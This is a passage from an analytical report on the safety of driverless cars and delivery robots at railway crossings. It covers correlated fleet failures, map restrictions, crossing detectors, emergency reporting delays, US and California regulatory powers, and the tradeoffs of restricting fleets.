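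The five-second limit is more debatable. A crash 25 seconds after the driver took over may have nothing to do with FSD, but a driver who grabs the wheel six seconds before impact may be trying to escape a situation that FSD created. Tesla could show how much the choice of limit matters by publishing the crash counts for both.

Tesla's numbers can't support a claim as strong as "10x safer", but that doesn't mean FSD is less safe than human driving. Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD together with a supervising driver, so it could not show how the software would perform without one.

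### When every car makes the same mistake

Critics also object to average crash rates because cars that share software can all fail together. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on a given night, independently of one another. About three will make it on a typical night, and more than ten will do so only about once in nine years. Now suppose that 3,000 driverless cars share a flaw that some condition triggers on one night in 1,000. The average is still three failures a night, but all 3,000 happen on the same night and none happen on the other 999.

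A city can cope with three stalled cars a night much more easily than with 3,000 at once, even if the average is the same. Real incidents fall between these extremes. The San Francisco blackout caused over 1,500 stalls, and three Waymo cars entered the same closure on Route 101 in November. Neither event would change a crash rate much. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that documented hundreds of incidents, including some that involved blocked emergency crews and flooded streets. Waymo told CNN that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, which is true but doesn't address the concern about failures that come in clusters.

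Shared software also spreads corrections, which is a real advantage over human drivers, who can't all be corrected at once. Waymo has updated its whole fleet in about two weeks. Trains hit 2,154 vehicles at US crossings in 2021 and 2,264 in 2024, so human drivers as a group did not get any better in those years. However, some of Waymo's failures continued after its recalls, and one update introduced the school bus defect.

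Which effect is larger depends on how long a correction takes. If a defect causes failures at a rate $r$ per mile and the fleet drives $m$ miles a week, the expected number of failures before a fix that takes $T$ weeks is about

$$1 + rmT.$$

The total number of failures from a defect is the one that reveals it plus those that happen before it is repaired. Suppose a defect causes one failure per million miles and takes eight weeks to repair, the time from Waymo's first known school bus violation to the end of its repair rollout. A fleet that drives four million miles a week has its first failure after about two days, then 32 more before the repair is complete. A fleet a tenth of the size has its first failure after two and a half weeks, then about three more. The larger fleet's operator can discover the defect sooner, but has to repair it ten times faster to keep the total as low.

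The formula also assumes that somebody recognises the first failure as a failure. After Austin, Waymo changed how its cars behave at similar crossings but maintained that the stop had been safe. If a company acts only on collisions, it might not discover a defect at railway crossings until a train hits an occupied car.

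## What can keep machines out of a train's path, and who can require it?

Some protections work even if the car's software has an undiscovered defect. An operator can keep its cars away from certain crossings, and a railway can look for obstacles or warn its train crews. But these measures depend on someone having the right information and passing it on in time.

### Restricting the route

The quickest measure is for engineers to mark a zone around a railway on the map, so that the software rejects any route through it. A milder version lets cars cross the tracks but not stop on them or drive along them. Waymo's temporary restriction after the Austin incident was one example.

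The main advantage of narrowing the conditions in which a fleet can drive is speed. According to FOX Business, Waymo did this across its whole fleet on 20 April, the same day one of its cars drove into a flood. A month later, it was still developing a final remedy.

A restriction fails if the map or the car's estimate of its position is wrong. It can also make trips longer, and a neighbourhood reachable only by crossing a railway would lose the service.

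### A wrong turn in Oxnard

Human drivers can benefit from better maps too. Before dawn on 24 February 2015, a truck driver in Oxnard, California, was navigating with Google Maps. He turned right onto a railway, 57 feet before the street he wanted, and got stuck about 80 feet along the track. A commuter train hit the truck about 12 minutes later, according to the NTSB's *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire*. The crash killed the train's engineer and injured 32 other people on board.

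The driver had been on duty for almost 24 hours. The NTSB gave acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area as the probable cause, but it also concluded that he would have been less likely to make the turn if his app had shown the crossing. That conclusion is a judgement about one tired driver and wasn't tested in a trial, and the crossing already had plenty of signs. But another driver had made the same wrong turn there in 2010, so the layout was probably part of the problem.

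In December 2016, the NTSB recommended that 14 companies add crossing data to their navigation apps. Google had agreed to do this in 2015, using federal data on 250,000 crossings. But in 2017 it told the NTSB that it also had to avoid "overcrowding" its map, according to TechSpot.

By September 2019, the NTSB had closed the recommendation for only two of its 14 recipients, as leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2019) noted when they wrote to the other 12. Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* (2019) says Garmin and TomTom had complied. In a letter to OpenStreetMap US, the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2023), accepted the work of its contributors, who had been updating crossings since 2017. A year later, Homendy (2024) said in *Oral Testimony on Transportation and Infrastructure United States House of Representatives* that Waze now warned drivers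 about crossings but Google, Apple and Microsoft had yet to act. Google owns Waze, so the obstacle was probably not technical.

The operator of a driverless car can do more with the same data. The car's planning software can treat the track as closed except for crossing, whereas an alert is one more thing for a tired driver to notice. The car must still know where it is, because an error of 57 feet (about 17 metres) would put its right turn in the wrong place.

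Oxnard and the railway also made a cheap physical change by extending the white line at the road's edge up to the track and putting reflective posts beside it. New York State had done much the same in Mount Kisco after navigation devices led two drivers onto the tracks in 2008. Clear lines and posts should help cameras as well as people, though the NTSB's brief gives no crash counts from before and after.

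### Notice of new track and roadworks

A rail agency knows months ahead when a line will open, and a road crew usually knows about a closure days ahead. Either could send operators the location, the dates and the temporary lane layout in a standard format.

SlashGear says Waymo is an official partner of Valley Metro, the agency whose tracks its car drove along in Phoenix. The two were therefore already in contact, which makes it a little more likely that Waymo had heard of the new line, but doesn't show that anyone told the company about roadworks on a particular day. Official data can also contain errors. In June 2016, the FRA was still checking its crossing data for errors before giving them to navigation companies.

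California has created a faster channel for emergencies. Local emergency officials can electronically close an area to driverless vehicles, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This could work well after a derailment or if a gate sticks. But two minutes is six times the minimum warning time at a signalled crossing, so the order would not save a car when a train is already close.

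### Messages from the crossing

A radio connected to the crossing's signals could also warn vehicles directly that a train is coming. Equipped cars would receive the message even in fog or before the crossing came into view. But if the same track circuit triggers both the lights and the radio, the message is sent no earlier than the lights come on. To warn cars earlier, the railway would have to transmit the train's position from further up the line.

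If a crossing's radio breaks, the car receives nothing, just as it would if no train were coming. To fix this, the crossing could send "no train" every second, and the car would treat the crossing as unsafe after a few seconds of silence. The car's map would need to show which crossings have a radio.

Homendy told Congress in 2024 that the NTSB had for decades been asking the Department of Transportation to develop and test in-vehicle train warnings. "We're still waiting," she said. A driverless fleet could not have relied on these warnings nationwide then.

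### Gates and obstacle detectors

Better barriers have the most impressive results. Mineta Transportation Institute's *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* (2026) cites a North Carolina project in which gates on all four sides of a crossing and barriers along the middle of the road cut driver violations by up to 98%. But these barriers mainly stop people from driving around a lowered gate, and none of the known driverless incidents began that way. They would do little for a car already queued on the tracks.

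The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Increasing Safety* (2026) credits upgrades at 327 crossings on Florida's Brightline railway with a 30% fall in collisions and trespassing incidents. It is a press release about the administration's own spending, and it compares only the first quarter of 2026, when the Miami robot was hit, with the same quarter a year earlier.

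Cameras at the crossing could detect a stuck vehicle. *Intelligent Railroad Grade Crossing* (Amin, Chimba and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype with two cameras that watch for trains and four that watch the crossing. Its software runs on a small, cheap computer at about ten frames per second. The paper reports a precision of 96%, but precision doesn't measure how many stuck vehicles the system misses, which matters more here.

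The prototype lowers the gate if the crossing is clear. If it detects an obstruction, it raises the gate and displays a warning on an electronic sign. This could let a trapped car out, but a false detection would leave the road open in front of a train. The system controls only the gate and the sign, so the train's crew would get no warning.

A detector would have to alert the crew more than a minute before the train reached the crossing, because a freight train at 55 mph has to start braking by then. At that point the gates are still up and cars are crossing normally, so the detector would have to ignore moving traffic and react only when something had stayed on the rails for, say, 15 seconds. It would easily detect a truck that was stuck for 12 minutes, but if a car stopped on the rails 30 seconds before the train arrived, the alert would come too late for the train to stop.

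False alarms would also stop many trains. Amin and colleagues cite a 2022 federal study with a false-positive rate of 30%. Even if the chance of a false alarm were one in 1,000 at each crossing, a train that passed 327 crossings would have a 28% chance of at least one needless stop.

### From a bystander to a train that can stop

At each crossing, railways must post a blue sign with an emergency telephone number and the crossing's identification number. Calls normally go to a centre open day and night, although smaller railways may use an outside service or an automated answering system.

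Suppose a bystander sees a delivery robot stuck on the rails. The table compares calling the number on the sign with calling the delivery company first, using illustrative delays in seconds.

| Step | Call to the railway | Call to the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander realises that the robot is stuck | 60 | 60 |
| The bystander finds a number and gets through | 60 | 120 |
| The company locates the robot and contacts the railway | Not needed | 180 |
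| The railway identifies the crossing and any approaching train | 45 | 45 |
| A dispatcher reaches the crew by radio | 30 | 30 |
| The crew applies the brakes | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 440 |

A freight train at 55 mph covers about 3 miles in 200 seconds and may need another mile to stop. To avoid a collision, it must be more than 4 miles away when the robot gets stuck. If the bystander calls the company first, that distance rises to nearly 8 miles.

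By these numbers, there was enough time in both Oxnard and Miami, but the longest delay can be the time before anyone calls. In Oxnard, the blue signs were in place, but the truck driver told police he had been too panicked even to call 911. The crew braked only about 8 seconds before the collision. In Miami, the robot had reportedly been on the tracks for about 15 minutes, but the train arrived within minutes of the call to "the company".

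An operator could avoid most of that delay. Its software tracks where the robot is and whether it is moving, and its map could include the emergency number for every crossing. An automatic alert to the railway would leave only the last three steps, which take about 80 seconds. If the robot's power or data connection failed, the operator's system would have to raise the alarm because it had lost contact with a robot last located on a railway.

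California's new rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. The DMV's summary doesn't mention any duty for a company to call the railway when one of its cars is stuck on the tracks.

### Who can order a change?

Several American authorities have some power over this problem, but none of them controls the whole of it.

| Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
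| NHTSA | Investigate vehicle defects and order recalls | Covers vehicles made mainly for public roads |
| NTSB | Investigate and recommend changes | Cannot order anyone to follow its advice |
| FRA | Set rules for railways, including crossing signals and emergency signs | Does not license cars or their software |
| California DMV | Grant, restrict, suspend or revoke permits for driverless vehicles | Covers only California |
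| California Public Utilities Commission | Grant permits to carry passengers | Covers only California |

NHTSA can also apply informal pressure. In November 2025, it asked Waymo whether the company had stopped operating at the times when children travel to and from school, as the school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA did not order Waymo to stop, but it can open an investigation.

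The NTSB can investigate an incident even if there was no collision. It is investigating the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, although no crash occurred. It could presumably also examine a near miss at a railway crossing. But the response to its map recommendation shows how long companies can take when nobody can compel them to act.

Congress may change these powers. Land Line reports that a truckers' association has urged a committee to reject HR 7390, a proposed national framework, because the association wants driverless trucks to be independently validated before they use the roads.

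### California's rules of April 2026

Until April 2026, the DMV could formally respond to a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the department can now also reduce a fleet's size, hours or area, exclude a type of road, or require a person in the car. The freeway order against Waymo is one such restriction. The DMV could use the same power to keep a company's cars away from railway crossings.

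The new rules also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised, and to include whether it stopped on rail tracks. This should eventually provide much better data than bystanders' videos. However, a case counts only if the car is in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that stops between the gates and then leaves by itself, as the one in San Diego apparently did, would not count, and neither would a car that moves after a remote worker gives it advice. The reports could therefore leave out most near misses on railways.

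Police can now send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The Assembly's paper says this began on 1 January 2026, but Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) gives 1 July. The later date is more plausible because the DMV didn't adopt the rules until 28 April. The company has 72 hours to forward a notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the car was a clear danger to others.

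New companies must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase before they can move an ordinary car to the next phase. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a failure shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 17,000 miles. It provides very little evidence about safety at railway crossings, so most of that evidence has to come from the written safety case that the DMV also requires.

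### Do delivery robots fall between the authorities?

On 28 January 2026, Jimmy Patronis, a congressman from Florida, wrote to the NTSB about the collision in Miami. Patronis (2026) asked seven questions, including whether the collision had triggered the railway's duty to report it, whether the agency was studying autonomous vehicles at crossings, and whether its advice should differ for vehicles with and without passengers.

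*Trains* magazine had also asked the NTSB whether it was investigating. Its article, *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* (Lassen, 2026), appeared two days after the letter and did not include an answer. Whether a collision must be reported depends on deaths, injuries, evacuations and the cost of damage. Nobody reported an injury and the robot was small, so this collision may well have fallen below the threshold.

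Delivery robots seem to fall into a partial regulatory gap. Federal vehicle safety law covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, which probably excludes a robot made for sidewalks. The FRA regulates the railway but not the robot. Florida law has a separate category for small delivery robots, which may use sidewalks and crosswalks and generally don't count as vehicles. Cities and counties there can add their own safety rules.

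Robots are subject to some regulation. Miami could probably require an operator to keep its robots off certain crossings or to call the railway when one gets stuck. Without such a rule, it is hard to identify any authority responsible for ensuring that operators do these things.

### Should cities have a say?

California cities have less power over driverless cars than Florida cities have over delivery robots. San Diego's transit agency, MTS, can investigate why a Waymo car broke its crossing gate and report it to the state, but it can't keep the company's cars off streets that cross its tracks. The state gave Waymo permission to expand in San Diego in August 2026, KPBS reports.

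The MTS board had already voted 12 to 1 in January to ask the state to let cities decide whether to allow driverless vehicles, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). Sean Elo-Rivera, the city council member who proposed the resolution, mentioned safety but mainly argued that companies should not replace drivers without the community having a say. San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, welcomed the service. After the incident on the trolley tracks in November, Elo-Rivera said he had begun talking to two state legislators about giving cities at least some authority.

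Supporters of local control argue that cities deal with the consequences but lack the data to understand them. Hatlestad (2026), a member of a San Diego climate group, writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo gives the state data on where and for how long its cars stop away from the kerb. But the company has had this data redacted as confidential, so a transit agency can't tell how often Waymo's cars block the tracks.

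The best argument against local control is that every city could write different rules, so a car might have to follow several sets on one trip. A city could also cite safety to justify protecting its taxi drivers from competition. This concern is plausible because the January resolution combined the two issues.

Some forms of local control avoid these problems. The state could require companies to give each railway data on stops near its tracks. It could also let transit agencies request a restriction at a particular crossing, which the DMV would approve or reject. Neither change would allow a city to ban the service.

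Germany involves regional authorities earlier. Under a law in force since 2021, a federal agency approves the driverless vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law separately approves the area where it will operate. The operator must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre. An official can therefore ask about a level crossing before the service starts. The disadvantage is that an operator needs a new approval for each new area, even if its vehicles have performed well elsewhere.

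### Restrict first, or fix while driving?

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has summed up the cautious position as "Prove it before you deploy it," Hatlestad reports. The DMV has taken this position on freeways, where Waymo must show it has corrected the problem before resuming service. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the logs and can run the tests. It also protects road workers, train passengers and others who did not choose the risk.

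The opposing argument is that restrictions can lead to more deaths if driverless cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) repeats a company claim of 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers. That figure is probably for serious injuries, because the 82% reduction in all injury crashes means only five to six times fewer, which is still a large difference.

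*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the company's safety claim with the DMV's freeway order. The two are compatible because cars with a low average crash rate can still be dangerous in rare situations.

The harm a restriction does depends mostly on how broad it is. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars that drives four million miles a week stops for eight weeks, and human drivers cover all 32 million miles instead. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, an illustrative figure, and driverless cars have 82% fewer, or 0.72, there will be about 105 more injury crashes. That is an upper estimate because, according to Hatlestad, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California over 18 months were without a passenger. If human drivers had to replace only half the miles, the increase would be about 40.

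Suppose the company instead keeps driving but avoids certain railway crossings, and the detours add 1% to its mileage. Over the same eight weeks, the extra 320,000 miles would cause about 0.2 injury crashes. The Oxnard collision alone killed or injured 33 people. Overall safety is therefore a strong argument against stopping a whole fleet, but a weak one against keeping it away from a few crossings.

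There is no good estimate of what the public loses while Waymo stays off freeways, because the published comparisons with human drivers exclude them. The restriction moves some trips onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

A rule that keeps autonomous cars off rail crossings until a fix is shown also needs a realistic standard of proof. If the company had to prove that trains hit its cars no more often than they hit human drivers, the restriction would last for decades. For a defect like the late stop in Austin, the DMV or another regulator could instead ask for 300 test approaches to a crossing without a failure, with the lights starting when the car is at different distances. The regulator could then reopen the crossings in stages and require the company to report any stop too close to the rails.
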